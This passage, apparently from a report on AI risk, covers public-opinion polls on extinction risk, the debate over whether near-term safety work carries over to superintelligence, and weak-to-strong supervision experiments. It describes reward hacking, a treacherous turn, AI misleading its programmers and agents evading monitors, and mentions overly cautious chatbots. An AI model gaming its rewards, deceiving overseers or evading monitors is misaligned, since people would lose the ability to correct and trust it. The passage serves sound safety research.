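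These figures are less informative than they look. People could agree with "until it is proven safe" whether they expect engineers to supply the proof next year or think no proof is possible, and only the latter are asking for a permanent ban. The Sanders and Casar bill combines a pause on AI with a ban on superintelligence, so a voter who wanted only one of them might still support the bill. The Future of Life Institute was also campaigning for the policy it asked about, and an organisation that writes its own questions can choose wording that favours its position, though this is no reason to think it falsified anything.

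Competition with China is the main argument against slowing down AI development, and Americans seem to want both to compete and to be safe, but to put safety first. In a CBS poll, most respondents said the United States needs to develop AI to compete and must do so faster than China. When Reuters/Ipsos made people choose that same week, 73 per cent thought it more important to develop AI safely and responsibly, and 23 per cent thought it more important to stay ahead of other countries. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half gave the same importance to competing with China. None of these pollsters asked how large a Chinese lead people would accept in return for safety, which an official considering a slowdown would have to decide.

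### AI among people's other worries

In a July 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, 70 per cent of American voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, the wording of that year's one-sentence statement. In the same poll, 72 per cent wanted to slow AI development. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* cites the 70 per cent result for comparison. Voters did not have to rank AI against other dangers, so they could have said the same about many others.

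Gallup (2026) asks Americans, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" and lets them answer in their own words. In February 2026, 29 per cent named the government or political leaders, 20 per cent immigration, 11 per cent the economy in general and 8 per cent inflation, according to *Government, immigration top Americans' concerns* (2026). AI was not among these four. When Gallup asked a similar question worldwide, the economy came first with a median of 23 per cent, according to Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026).

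The low rank doesn't contradict the 70 per cent, just as the 3 per cent in the University College London survey didn't show that researchers dismiss existential risk. Gallup's question sets an even higher bar, because respondents have to weigh AI against every other problem in the country.

Answers to Gallup's question can also change quickly. The share naming immigration rose from 10 to 20 per cent between January and February 2026. A dramatic AI incident could presumably cause a similar rise in the share naming AI, at least for a while. But the incidents of that summer had not put AI at the top of voters' priorities by the midterm elections. Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, reported on 29 October that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran ranked highest.

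### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

Andrew Ng feared that talk of killer AI was drawing attention away from lost jobs, and Steven Pinker thought people had a limited "worry budget". If worry is limited in this way, news about the risk of extinction from AI should make people care less about the harms AI already causes.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments to test whether warnings of existential risk make people less concerned about AI's immediate harms. According to DIZH, a research initiative of Zurich's universities, the 10,800 participants lived in the United States and Britain. They read news headlines that either presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits, and then said how concerned they were about different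 risks.

People who read about catastrophe became more concerned about it, but they remained just as worried about bias, misinformation and job losses. Whatever they had read, people were much more concerned about these immediate harms than about extinction. The ABC poll found the same order in the general population. In that poll, 73 per cent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure systems and 65 per cent saw a high risk of many lost jobs, each about twice the share who saw a high risk of extinction.

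With so many participants, the experiments would probably have revealed any sizeable distraction effect. Not finding one is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry to divide among AI's dangers. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a blog post on the study, goes further and treats the whole distraction claim as false. Emma Hoes was more careful when she told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems.

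Her caution is justified, because Ng and Pinker were also worried about resources that are scarcer than concern. A reader can worry about two problems at once, but a legislative committee can hold only so many hearings and a researcher has one career. Someone could test that version of the claim by checking whether funding for work on bias or job losses fell as funding for work on extinction rose. Brief exposure to headlines also could not show what years of alarming news might do.

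Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They argued that warnings of extinction had not produced lasting public mobilisation, and recommended talking about jobs, relationships and mental health instead. Trippenbach works for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public, so the aim was to find the most effective message rather than the most accurate one. If the paper is right, Ng had less to fear, because warnings that move few people to act are unlikely to take much effort away from other causes.

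### The event at Harvard

At a public event at Harvard on 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a physicist at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, including the suggestion that language models may understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

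Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after. They asked people to choose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. Of about 180 people present, 89 completed both surveys with answers that could be matched.

The median answer rose from the 40–60 per cent range to the 60–80 per cent range, which makes the change look larger than it was because the median can only move by a whole range at a time. Of the 89 people, 54 stayed in the same range, 29 moved up and 6 moved down. The average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent.

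| How much people had heard before | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers changed their estimates most, and their confidence in their answers also rose most. The fall among self-described experts comes from two people, so it means very little. Before the event, newcomers and experts had given similar estimates. This is some evidence against Severin Field's view that scepticism comes from not knowing the arguments, but it is weak because newcomers who thought the idea absurd probably would not have attended.

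The study's main limitation is that its audience had chosen to attend an evening talk about a book with "Everyone Dies" in its title. Before the talk, 93 per cent of them agreed with the statement on extinction risk, and afterwards 96 per cent did. In a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates, only about 40 per cent agreed with the same statement, so the audience was not representative even of the university's students.

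Some of the change may also have come from people who felt they should agree with the speaker, although their answers were anonymous. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If none of them had changed their minds, the share who moved up would have been 22 per cent instead of 33. There was no comparison group, and nobody surveyed the audience again weeks later. Soares gave the talk and co-wrote the study, so he had an interest in showing that the talk persuaded people.

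Even so, the result is stronger than Field's, whose short readings barely changed researchers' concern. The Harvard audience heard an hour of live argument, compared with five minutes of reading in Field's study, and most of them did not work in AI research. The study suggests that interested newcomers can be persuaded, but it did not test whether a similar event with a sceptical speaker would have moved them just as far in the other direction.

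### The public compared with researchers

Researchers and the public differ more about the benefits of AI than about its harms. O'Donovan and colleagues' 2024 survey of researchers included some questions from a 2023 Office for National Statistics survey of the British public. Eighty-seven per cent of the researchers thought AI's benefits equalled or outweighed its risks, compared with 57 per cent of the public. Fewer than 1 per cent of researchers thought AI could have no positive effect on people's lives, compared with 36 per cent of the public.

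When researchers and the public picked possible harms from a list, they chose the same top three: disinformation, use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime. The fourth was worse customer service for the public and reduced social contact for researchers. The researchers came from 92 countries and the public only from Britain, but O'Donovan and colleagues found no large differences between British researchers and the other researchers.

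They also describe a survey by Bao and colleagues of 2,352 AI scientists, 41 per cent of whom saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21 per cent of the public. So scientists who are enthusiastic about AI don't necessarily think it is safe. In a comparison by Pew, 1,013 AI experts were more optimistic than the public but, like the public, wanted more regulation.

Researchers and the public seem to be further apart on how fast AI should be developed. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, as many researchers preferred a slower pace as a faster one. The year before, American voters had preferred slowing down to speeding up by nine to one. The two surveys worded their questions differently, however. Researchers may also have moved closer to the public since then, as more than half of those in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

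In the Forecasting Research Institute's comparison, members of the public usually predicted slower progress than experts did, so their caution doesn't seem to come from expecting more of the technology. People can reasonably want to slow AI down because they distrust those in charge of it, whatever they think it will be able to do by 2030.

### What officials can learn from the polls

Distrust of AI companies is one of the most consistent findings. In 2023, 82 per cent of voters did not trust the companies to regulate themselves, and in September 2026, 74 per cent of adults had little or no trust in the companies' leaders. Eighty-six per cent told Quinnipiac that AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development, and only 9 per cent disagreed. Because the question mentioned slower development, the answers are better evidence of support than agreement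 that something is a "priority". An official can be fairly confident that a law requiring such standards would be popular. Support for a ban on superintelligence is less certain, since nobody has asked voters what they would give up for it.

Public opinion on AI may not decide many votes. AP-NORC found that 67 per cent of adults disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI, but few thought either party had an advantage on it. About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, so a politician from either party could take up the issue without opposing most of their own voters.

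The polls provide almost no evidence of how large the risk is. Most respondents have no evidence about it beyond what they hear from researchers, companies and journalists. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69 per cent had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. If a million people believe one scientist's warning, an official who treats their concern as a million further pieces of evidence is counting the same warning a million times. If the companies reassured the public with an advertising campaign, the polls would change without the systems becoming any safer.

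## Arguments over whether near-term safety work carries over

Surveys and polls have not settled how large the risk from superintelligence is, so officials must choose safety policies without knowing. In 2016 the White House thought this hardly mattered, because almost the same policies would suit a large risk or a small one. That reasoning holds only if safety work on present systems also helps people control far more capable ones, which researchers were already debating that year.

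### Four things that might carry over

Suppose a company sells a software agent that sometimes deletes its customers' files, and engineers build a monitor that catches the deletions. The monitor is a technique that might fail against an agent that can hide what it deletes. The engineers have also gained knowledge, such as which instructions lead agents to delete things. They, and any regulator who learned to ask for such monitors, are people and institutions that can move on to the next problem. If the company held the product back until the monitor worked, its managers showed a willingness to act, and they might do so again when more is at stake.

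A person can be optimistic about some of these and pessimistic about others. The monitor could be useless against a superintelligence while the engineers were still the best people to design the monitor's replacement. A company could also have excellent techniques but not use them because a competitor was about to release a product.

### Five problems and a cleaning robot

The best-known case for transfer comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which says little about superintelligence. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) studied accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. They thought that discussing superintelligent agents with the wrong objective could become needlessly speculative, and that researchers would usually make more progress on practical problems in existing machine learning. Olah (2016) made a similar complaint about earlier discussions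 when announcing the paper in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* sorts five problems by where the design goes wrong. With side effects and reward hacking, the designers have written down the wrong objective. With scalable oversight, they would recognise good behaviour, but checking it often is impractical. With safe exploration and distributional shift, the objective is right, but the system does harm while it is still learning or because its training did not prepare it for new surroundings. The office-cleaning robot examples in this table come from the paper. The last column illustrates what the same fault might mean in a much more capable system.

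| Problem | The cleaning robot | A far more capable system |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room | Uses up resources that people need because its objective does not mention them |
| Reward hacking | Earns reward for seeing no mess, so it closes its eyes | Takes control of the people or machines that score it |
| Scalable oversight | Can't ask about every object, so it may throw away a phone with the sweet wrappers | Produces research that no person is able to check |
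| Safe exploration | Tries out a wet mop on an electrical socket | Tries out a strategy on a power grid and causes damage that nobody can undo |
| Distributional shift | Learned to use harsh chemicals in a factory and uses them in an office | Behaved well in training but now has opportunities that it never had there |

Amodei himself connected these problems to superintelligence in an interview with Seth Baum, which Conn (2016) published as *Transcript*. He said that Bostrom's scenarios are roughly what happens when a system more powerful than people has the same problems. He was glad somebody was thinking about the extreme cases, but he preferred problems he could test. A researcher can guess that a system has a certain fault, find that it has only part of it, and try again, and Amodei thought science in general had gained a lot from this process.

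He reported that Oren Etzioni had said of the paper, "These are the right people asking the right questions." Amodei thought sceptics such as Etzioni had doubted the long-term risk largely because nobody could tell them how to work on it. Andrew Ng had made the same complaint. The paper's reception was therefore good evidence that both sides would support the same research, but it didn't show that the research would help control a superintelligence.

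Safety problems found in weak systems can also arise in strong ones, even if the solutions do not carry over. Amodei and colleagues considered penalising a robot for any change to its surroundings, but it would then also resist changes that other people made. They considered penalising its influence instead, measured by how precisely its actions control what happens next. By that measure, a button that cuts the power to a million homes gives the robot very little influence, because it has only two choices, to press the button or not. The robot might also smash a vase so that it no longer has the power to smash it later. Engineers could discover all these faults with a toy robot in a simulated room, so they could learn something about strong systems from experiments on weak ones.

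Two of the paper's proposals against reward hacking could work on a cleaning robot but fail on a superintelligence, because they would probably become less reliable as the system got stronger. One is a trip wire, a weakness that engineers leave in place to see whether the system exploits it. A capable enough agent might recognise the trip wire and avoid it while cheating somewhere else. The other is a second AI agent that searches for cases in which the first earns reward it doesn't deserve, but this checker has to be more powerful than the agent it checks.

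Amodei and colleagues expected practical work to help against many kinds of risk, near or distant. Their claim is convincing for knowledge of how systems fail but less so for techniques, because some techniques work only while the overseer is more capable than the system.

### Prosaic alignment

Paul Christiano, one of the paper's co-authors, argued in November 2016 that people might build AGI by giving existing kinds of learning systems much more computing power, without any fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works. He called this "prosaic AGI" and put its probability above 10 per cent. Prosaic alignment is research on how to align such a system.

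Christiano illustrated the danger with a business run entirely by a system that learns by trial and reward to maximise profit. Owners and the law can control such businesses as long as they are weak, but stronger ones might outcompete human firms, manipulate officials and influence government policy. He thought nobody had a method ready for making such a system pursue its owners' wishes rather than some easily measured quantity.

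Ng had said that he didn't know how to work productively on the problem. Christiano replied that researchers already knew roughly what a prosaic AGI would look like, so if they couldn't do useful work now, they would have a problem when it arrived. He also argued that waiting until the right design is known multiplies the value of an hour's work by at most 1 divided by the probability of the most likely design. Suppose that a solution depends completely on which of several designs proves to be right, and that the most likely one has a probability of one in four. Work on that design today has a one-in-four chance of being useful, so an hour of work once the right design is known is worth at most four hours now.

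The limit is useful only if somebody has already thought of the right design. If the best candidate has a one in a hundred chance of being right, waiting until the design is known could make each hour of work a hundred times more productive. Christiano answered that work based on a wrong guess would still help, because whatever AGI people did build would probably use many of the same techniques. He also wanted to know early if aligning a prosaic AGI was infeasible, because preventing a catastrophe would then depend on getting developers to cooperate.

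### Money, talent and allies

Ng and Steven Pinker had warned that work on superintelligence takes resources away from present problems. In *Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?*, the AI safety researcher Krakovna (2018) considered money, talent and media attention separately. She argued that donors such as Elon Musk and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy would be unlikely to pay for safety work that didn't generalise to advanced AI, so their grants took nothing from work on present harms. She added that few researchers had moved to long-term safety, and that the two fields tended to attract people with different motives.

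She conceded the point about the media, and said she would be very happy if journalists stopped writing about superintelligence and covered the safety and ethics of existing systems instead. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments have since suggested that even in the media, the two topics compete less than she feared.

Krakovna's reassurance about resources doesn't fit well with a strong claim that near-term safety work carries over. She described the funding for the two fields as two growing pies that barely overlapped. If most projects had served both purposes, we would expect more donors to have funded both fields. She did name two shared problems: interpretability, the study of how a model reaches its answers, and adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model. She wanted more people to work on these in present systems while asking whether the methods would scale to stronger ones.

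In 2022 the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper made a broader case, finding it very hard to imagine near-term AI problems being handled well without producing tools and policies that people could reuse when more was at stake. He expected self-driving cars to need better ways of detecting unfamiliar situations. Good recommendation software would have to distinguish what people truly want from what they seem to want, which is close to the question about inconsistent human preferences that Muehlhauser and Bostrom raised in 2014. Controlling AI weapons would require national and international law, and dealing with discriminatory software would require legal definitions of harm and ways for people to seek redress.

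Casper's legal examples are the most persuasive because a duty to submit to an audit doesn't depend on how the software works. But he also valued such laws because they could hinder risky systems. Someone who considers superintelligence a fantasy would see some of that hindrance as a drawback, so the two sides might still disagree about how strict the laws should be. Casper also assumed that the near-term work succeeds, but if nobody finds out how to infer what people want from what they click on, there is no method to carry over.

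Casper thought people worried about extinction had made needless enemies by dismissing those who work on present harms, and that the two groups needed each other in politics. Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors have also argued for building one research community. A reader of Casper's post disagreed, arguing that the people who build AI regard many campaigners on present harms as "annoying scolds", so an alliance could cost safety researchers influence with developers. Casper and the reader both relied mostly on personal impressions. Whether an alliance would help may depend on whether safety researchers need to persuade legislators or AI developers.

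### Horses and cars

In 2018 the researcher Jon Gauthier questioned whether solutions developed today would still apply when they were needed. His example was New York in the 1890s, which had more than 100,000 working horses. Their manure blew about as dust or washed through the streets in wet weather, and flies that bred in it helped spread typhoid. The average horse lasted less than three years, and people often left the carcasses in the street. Crossing sweepers cleared paths for pedestrians, carts took manure to blocks set aside for it, and factories turned dead horses into glue and fertiliser.

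A sensible planner would have invested in better ways to remove horse waste. Then cars and electric trams replaced the horses, and the problem went away. Gauthier also considered a problem that lasted. People still get hit by vehicles, but the methods for dealing with runaway horses look nothing like airbags and stop lights.

He thought the same could happen in AI, and listed assumptions that might not last, including that developers train a system before deploying it, that systems use gradient-based learning (which improves a model through many small adjustments), and that a system pursues separate tasks or objectives. If these assumptions failed, research on how to specify rewards might become obsolete too. He believed most of the assumptions he listed would be obsolete within decades, but admitted this was only an intuition.

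The horse example is good evidence that a paradigm change can make techniques worthless, but weaker evidence about institutions. Rules about which side of the road to use applied to cars as well as carriages, and cities already had officials responsible for the streets. Gauthier himself agreed that the most philosophical parts of AI safety could survive a change of paradigm. He doubted that this was true of the work Christiano and Amodei favoured, which was more technical and dealt with systems somewhat stronger than the current ones.

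The example also doesn't show how likely a change is. Cars replaced horses, but concrete and steel are still in use after more than a century, and engineers' research on how they fail has remained useful. Whatever the probability, Gauthier advises researchers to ask which assumptions each project needs and to spread their work across projects that need different ones.

### Problems that weak systems do not have

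MIRI researchers worried that weak systems would not reveal the most important problems, even without a paradigm change. Amodei and colleagues illustrated how this can happen with a cleaning robot. A robot that cleans more ordinarily uses more bleach, so a designer might reward it for the bleach it uses. This works until the robot searches harder for reward and starts pouring bleach down the drain. MIRI's president, Nate Soares, expected similar failures in advanced AI, with an objective that matches the designers' intentions at low levels of capability but departs from them at high ones. He also expected that a system that understood its programmers' beliefs would have a reason to mislead them.

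MIRI's answer was a programme called highly reliable agent design. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) describes it as one of the most controversial and ambitious approaches to AI safety. Researchers on this programme tried to describe good reasoning and decision-making completely and from first principles. For example, they wanted a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical facts that a system could work out in principle but has no time to compute. MIRI also hoped its work would carry over to later systems, but that work was theoretical rather than aimed at fixing current products. Its *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* claims that foundational research today will make aligned systems easier to develop.

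Soares compared the mistakes he feared to a decision the designers of the C programming language made in the early 1970s about how to mark the end of a piece of text. The decision seemed minor, but it was still causing security holes decades later. He did not expect every serious flaw to cause a disaster. He thought it more likely that a careful team would fail to build AGI at all, or would easily see that its system was misaligned but not know how to fix it.

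Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, assessed the programme in 2017. He agreed that existing theories of reasoning were unsatisfying and that some design mistakes could be catastrophic. But he found no case where a complete theory of this kind had helped anyone predict or fix a fault in a real AI system. He argued that if the theories would apply to advanced systems, some should already apply to existing ones, especially if the two were similar.

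Dewey gave about a 20 per cent chance that the programme would significantly help researchers build aligned systems if it matured and they did little other alignment work. He halved this to 10 per cent because he saw a more promising alternative in training systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. He still wanted MIRI's work to continue at about its existing size, partly because few others would do it. His estimates were personal judgements, and he warned that parts of his assessment were very likely to be wrong.

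Dewey and MIRI differed over how much warning people would get. Bostrom had described a "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well while it is weak and turns against people once it is strong enough to succeed. Dewey accepted that earlier systems would not show this failure. But he thought that if developers' lack of theory exposed them to many unknown problems, at least some would probably appear early, and researchers looking for them would notice. That is reasonable to expect of a typical problem, but a single problem that did not appear early could be enough for a catastrophe.

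Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, is much more pessimistic in *AGI Ruin*, but he doesn't think alignment is impossible in principle. He thinks people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future with all the simple ideas that work robustly in practice. So he, like Amodei, thinks people lack the knowledge to align a superintelligence. Amodei expects to get much of it from experiments on existing systems, while Yudkowsky doubts that people will get it in time.

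### Inoffensive products and work that companies would do anyway

Christiano supported near-term applications of alignment research, but in 2022 he warned against confusing the research with its applications. Companies were using alignment methods to make their products extremely cautious and inoffensive. He feared that if they presented this as a success for alignment, people annoyed by the products would turn against alignment in general. A chatbot that refuses to tell a rude joke has done what its maker wanted, but this is little evidence about whether a much stronger system would let people correct it.

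Casper agreed with the warning but thought the neglect of present harms was a far bigger cause of hostility to alignment. Both explanations could be right, since some critics may dislike cautious chatbots and others may dislike being ignored. This hostility matters because even a technique that carries over perfectly can go unused if voters or engineers associate it with a product they hated.

Another objection is that near-term work may not need more funding, even if it is useful. Customers will not buy a car that mistakes a lorry for the sky, so car makers already have a strong reason to fix such faults. Gauthier made the related point that much of what people call safety research is just machine learning done better. If companies would do the work anyway, a donor who pays for it adds very little, even if it helps with long-term control.

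The objection is strong for faults that lose a company customers. It is weaker when the harm falls on someone else, as with pollution, or when a company would keep its findings from competitors. Companies also have little commercial reason to study whether a monitor that works on this year's product would work on a system ten times as capable. A donor concerned with the long-term problem could therefore fund that research and leave basic repairs to the company. Dewey continued to fund MIRI for a similar reason, as he thought its work would likely be neglected without such support.

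### Whether the division makes sense

Conn watched the four White House meetings on AI in the summer of 2016 and noticed that researchers kept insisting on discussing only short-term issues. Yet much of the work they then described concerned control, transparency and bias, which she thought also mattered for advanced AI. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in 2019 that splitting the debate into near-term and long-term camps was a mistake, and that the connections between the two deserved more attention.

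Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone went further in 2020 and argued that the labels mix up how capable a system is with how soon or how lastingly it affects people, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. For example, an existing AI system might cause extreme harm by giving a false warning of a missile attack that starts a nuclear war. But a machine with human-level abilities might do nothing worse than put some people out of work.

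This is a good criticism of the labels, but it doesn't show that near-term work carries over. Dropping both terms doesn't settle whether a particular monitor will work on a system that is better than people at hiding things. The criticism does help with choosing projects, because "near-term" covers both the deletion monitor, which might fail against a cleverer agent, and an audit law, which might still work.

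### A calculation with invented numbers

A simple formula shows which disagreements about transfer matter most. Let p be the chance that the systems people will eventually need to control use today's methods. Let t be the share of near-term work that would be useful if they do, and u the share that would be useful if they do not. The expected transfer is then

p·t + (1 − p)·u.

If p is 0.7, t is 0.4 and u is 0.1, the result is 0.28 + 0.03 = 0.31, so on average a little under a third of the work would be useful. The three inputs are invented, and the table changes them one at a time.

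| Assumption | p | t | u | Expected transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.31 |
| Today's methods probably disappear | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.19 |
| Today's methods almost certainly last | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.37 |
| Little works on stronger systems, even with the same methods | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Most of it works on stronger systems with the same methods | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.59 |
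| Nothing survives a paradigm change | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.28 |
| A fair amount survives a paradigm change | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.37 |

With the starting values, adding 0.1 to t raises the result by 0.07, while adding 0.1 to p or u raises it by 0.03. So MIRI's concern that methods that work on weak systems will fail on strong ones of the same kind affects the result more than Gauthier's doubt about whether the methods will last. This changes if p is below one half, because the result then depends more on how well methods survive a paradigm change than on how well they work without one.

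Techniques and institutions need separate estimates. If t is 0.4 and u is 0.05 for techniques, lowering p from 0.7 to 0.3 cuts the expected transfer roughly in half, from about 0.30 to 0.16. If t is 0.5 and u is 0.4 for institutions, the same change lowers the expected transfer only from 0.47 to 0.43. Someone who completely accepts Gauthier's argument can therefore still have good reason to train inspectors.

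The formula can also account for the objection that companies would do some of this work anyway. If they would have done 60 per cent of the useful work without outside money, a donor adds 40 per cent of 0.31, or about 0.12.

The formula adds up the value of separate pieces of work, so its result does not measure how much of the control problem near-term work would solve. If nine methods out of ten worked on a superintelligence, but the one that failed was needed to keep it from disabling the other nine, a transfer of 0.9 would be worth little. MIRI's main worry is that safety does not add up in this way.

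### How the arguments stand in 2026

The leading AI systems are still large neural networks that learn through gradient-based training, as they were when Gauthier wrote eight years ago. That is evidence for a higher p, though eight years is short of the decades he spoke of. Other assumptions on his list have weakened. A single model now handles tasks that once needed separate systems, and software agents write and run programs whose effects no designer specified in advance.

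This has helped Christiano's side. Prosaic AGI now looks more likely than the 10 per cent minimum he gave it in 2016, and researchers can test proposals on models far closer to it than they could then. But this does not show that prosaic alignment is feasible. MIRI researchers had long thought it probably was not, so for them the continued use of neural networks is bad news. They can accept a p of 0.9 and still expect very little transfer because they think t is close to zero.

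Shorter timelines also favour transfer in some ways. If AI Impacts' respondents are right to expect high-level machine intelligence sooner than they did in 2016, there is less time for a paradigm change before it arrives, and today's engineers and regulators are more likely to still be in their jobs. But there is also less time to turn knowledge into working techniques, or to pass and test a law.

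Plans to automate AI research, which the signatories of the July 2026 letter warned about, are a reason to expect less transfer. Good declined to guess what principles machines would use once other machines designed them, and that guess is no easier now. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the first human-level systems use today's methods, and a 50 per cent chance that their successors still do if the first ones did. If abandoned methods never come back, p is 0.45 for the successors. With t and u at their starting values, the expected transfer falls from 0.31 to about 0.24. Near-term work might therefore help most with the systems that automate the research, and so only indirectly with superintelligence.

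By Dewey's reasoning, short forecasts should make MIRI's kind of theory less valuable, because advanced AI that arrives soon is more likely to resemble existing systems. Some theorists now reply that they don't need to finish their theories, because future AI systems could continue the research. People could use a half-developed theory to direct those systems, whereas without one they would have to rely more on the systems' own judgement about what matters. One critic accepted that some preparation is better than none but guessed that short timelines still make such research about ten times less useful. The critic argued that it takes time away from policy work and monitoring present models, and that a mistaken theory could misdirect the AI systems' research. The critic also suspected that theorists liked the argument because it justified what they were already doing.

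That dispute is hard to settle until there are AI systems that can take over the research. Part of the disagreement over t is easier to investigate, because developers now release series of increasingly capable models built in broadly the same way. Researchers can test how much of a method that works on a weak model still works on a stronger one.

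## Experiments on whether safety methods carry over to stronger systems

No superintelligence exists to test safety methods on, so researchers use stand-ins. In some experiments, a small model takes the place of people and a larger model that of the superintelligence. In others, researchers develop a method on one model and try it on a bigger one, or compare dozens of models to see which safety problems shrink as capability grows. The results extend to superintelligence only if the stand-in resembles it in the ways that matter for the method.

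### Learning from human preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method with the longest record, began as research on long-term alignment and was later used in commercial chatbots. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and reward, and programmers normally specify what earns the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), by Paul Christiano, Jan Leike, Dario Amodei and colleagues, based the reward on people's judgements instead. Christiano had argued for prosaic alignment the year before.

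*Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) describes the procedure. People watch two clips of the system's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and choose the one they prefer. A second model learns from many of these choices to predict what people would like, and the system then trains to get high scores from that model. To save people's time, the researchers trained several predictors and asked about the clips on which their predictions differed most.

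The experiments used Atari games and simulated robots as stand-ins. People gave feedback on less than 1 per cent of what the system did, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach it complex new behaviour. This was progress on scalable oversight.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) reports that learning from human preferences was by then a core part of training assistants such as ChatGPT. So research done with distant systems in mind helped with ordinary products, which counts against Andrew Ng's view that nobody could yet work on the problem productively. The method also worked on very different kinds of systems, first agents that play video games and later models that write text.

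Training on human preferences has carried over to stronger models so far because people could usually still tell which of two answers was better. Burns and colleagues expect it to scale poorly to superhuman models without further work. They ask what happens when a model writes a million lines of very complicated code. Someone comparing two such programs might choose the one that looks better, and the model would learn to write programs that look good. A sceptic could also deny that chatbots trained this way are a success for safety, since the training made them more useful and so gave companies a strong commercial reason to adopt it.

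People may be able to judge more with a model's help. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), people who worked on hard tasks with an unreliable chatbot did much better than the chatbot did alone or they did unaided. For this to extend to a superintelligence, people would have to be able to spot its mistakes, including any it made on purpose. The 2022 chatbot was often wrong, but not deliberately, so the experiment didn't test whether people could spot deliberate mistakes.

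### Weak teachers and strong students

Burns and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, wanted an experiment in which the supervisor really was less capable than the system it supervised. They used a weak model in place of people:

1. They trained a small model on correct answers to a task, then had it label new examples. It made many mistakes.
2. They trained a much larger model, the student, on those flawed labels.
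3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find the best it could do. They called this the ceiling.

They then calculated how much of the gap between the weak supervisor and the ceiling the student had recovered:

(student − weak supervisor) ÷ (ceiling − weak supervisor).

If the supervisor scores 60, the student scores 70 and the ceiling is 80, the result is (70 − 60) ÷ (80 − 60) = 0.5. The result would be 0 if the student copied its supervisor, mistakes included, and 1 if it ignored the mistakes and used everything it knew.

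The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and training the largest took about ten million times as much computing power as training the smallest. Student models nearly always outperformed their supervisors, but the margin depended heavily on the task.

| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Typically about half when a GPT-2-level model supervised GPT-4 | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers, even against the labels, which raised the figure to nearly 80% |
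| Chess puzzles | Close to zero with the smallest supervisors, above 40% when the two models were close in size | Going through two models of intermediate size |
| Predicting which chatbot answers people prefer | About 10%, and almost never above 20% | Extra training on the text itself, without labels |

Burns and colleagues attribute the gains to what the student already knows. A model trained on a great deal of text can probably tell a positive film review from a negative one, so the labels only have to indicate which question it should answer. The student may also learn the supervisor's mistakes. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. Stopping at the peak would have helped, but finding it required correct answers, which people would not have for a task beyond their abilities.

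"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" gives two reasons its experiment is probably too easy. First, a superhuman model will know in detail how people think and could learn to say what a person would say, whereas GPT-4 may not have had such knowledge of the GPT-2-level model that supervised it. Second, the student models were trained on text by people who could do these tasks well, but no human-written examples of superhuman performance exist for training a future model.

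They found the results highly encouraging overall. One reason for pessimism is that the students did worst at predicting people's preferences (the third row of the table), which is the step companies use to align chatbots. The experiments also measured only whether the student answered correctly. A superintelligence could know what people want but have a reason not to do it, and a high score on film reviews would not rule that out.

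### What the follow-up studies found

Later researchers studied why student models outperform their teachers and when they stop doing so. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) gives the example of a student with 60 per cent accuracy that learns from a teacher with 70 per cent accuracy and reaches 75 per cent. The paper attributes this gain to the two models having different knowledge, which the student combines. If so, the method should work less well when teacher and student have the same gaps in knowledge.

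*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves a related result. Under certain assumptions, a student model outperforms its teacher by at least as much as the two disagree. The main limits are the teacher's quality and the training objective, so a capable student cannot fully make up for a poor teacher.
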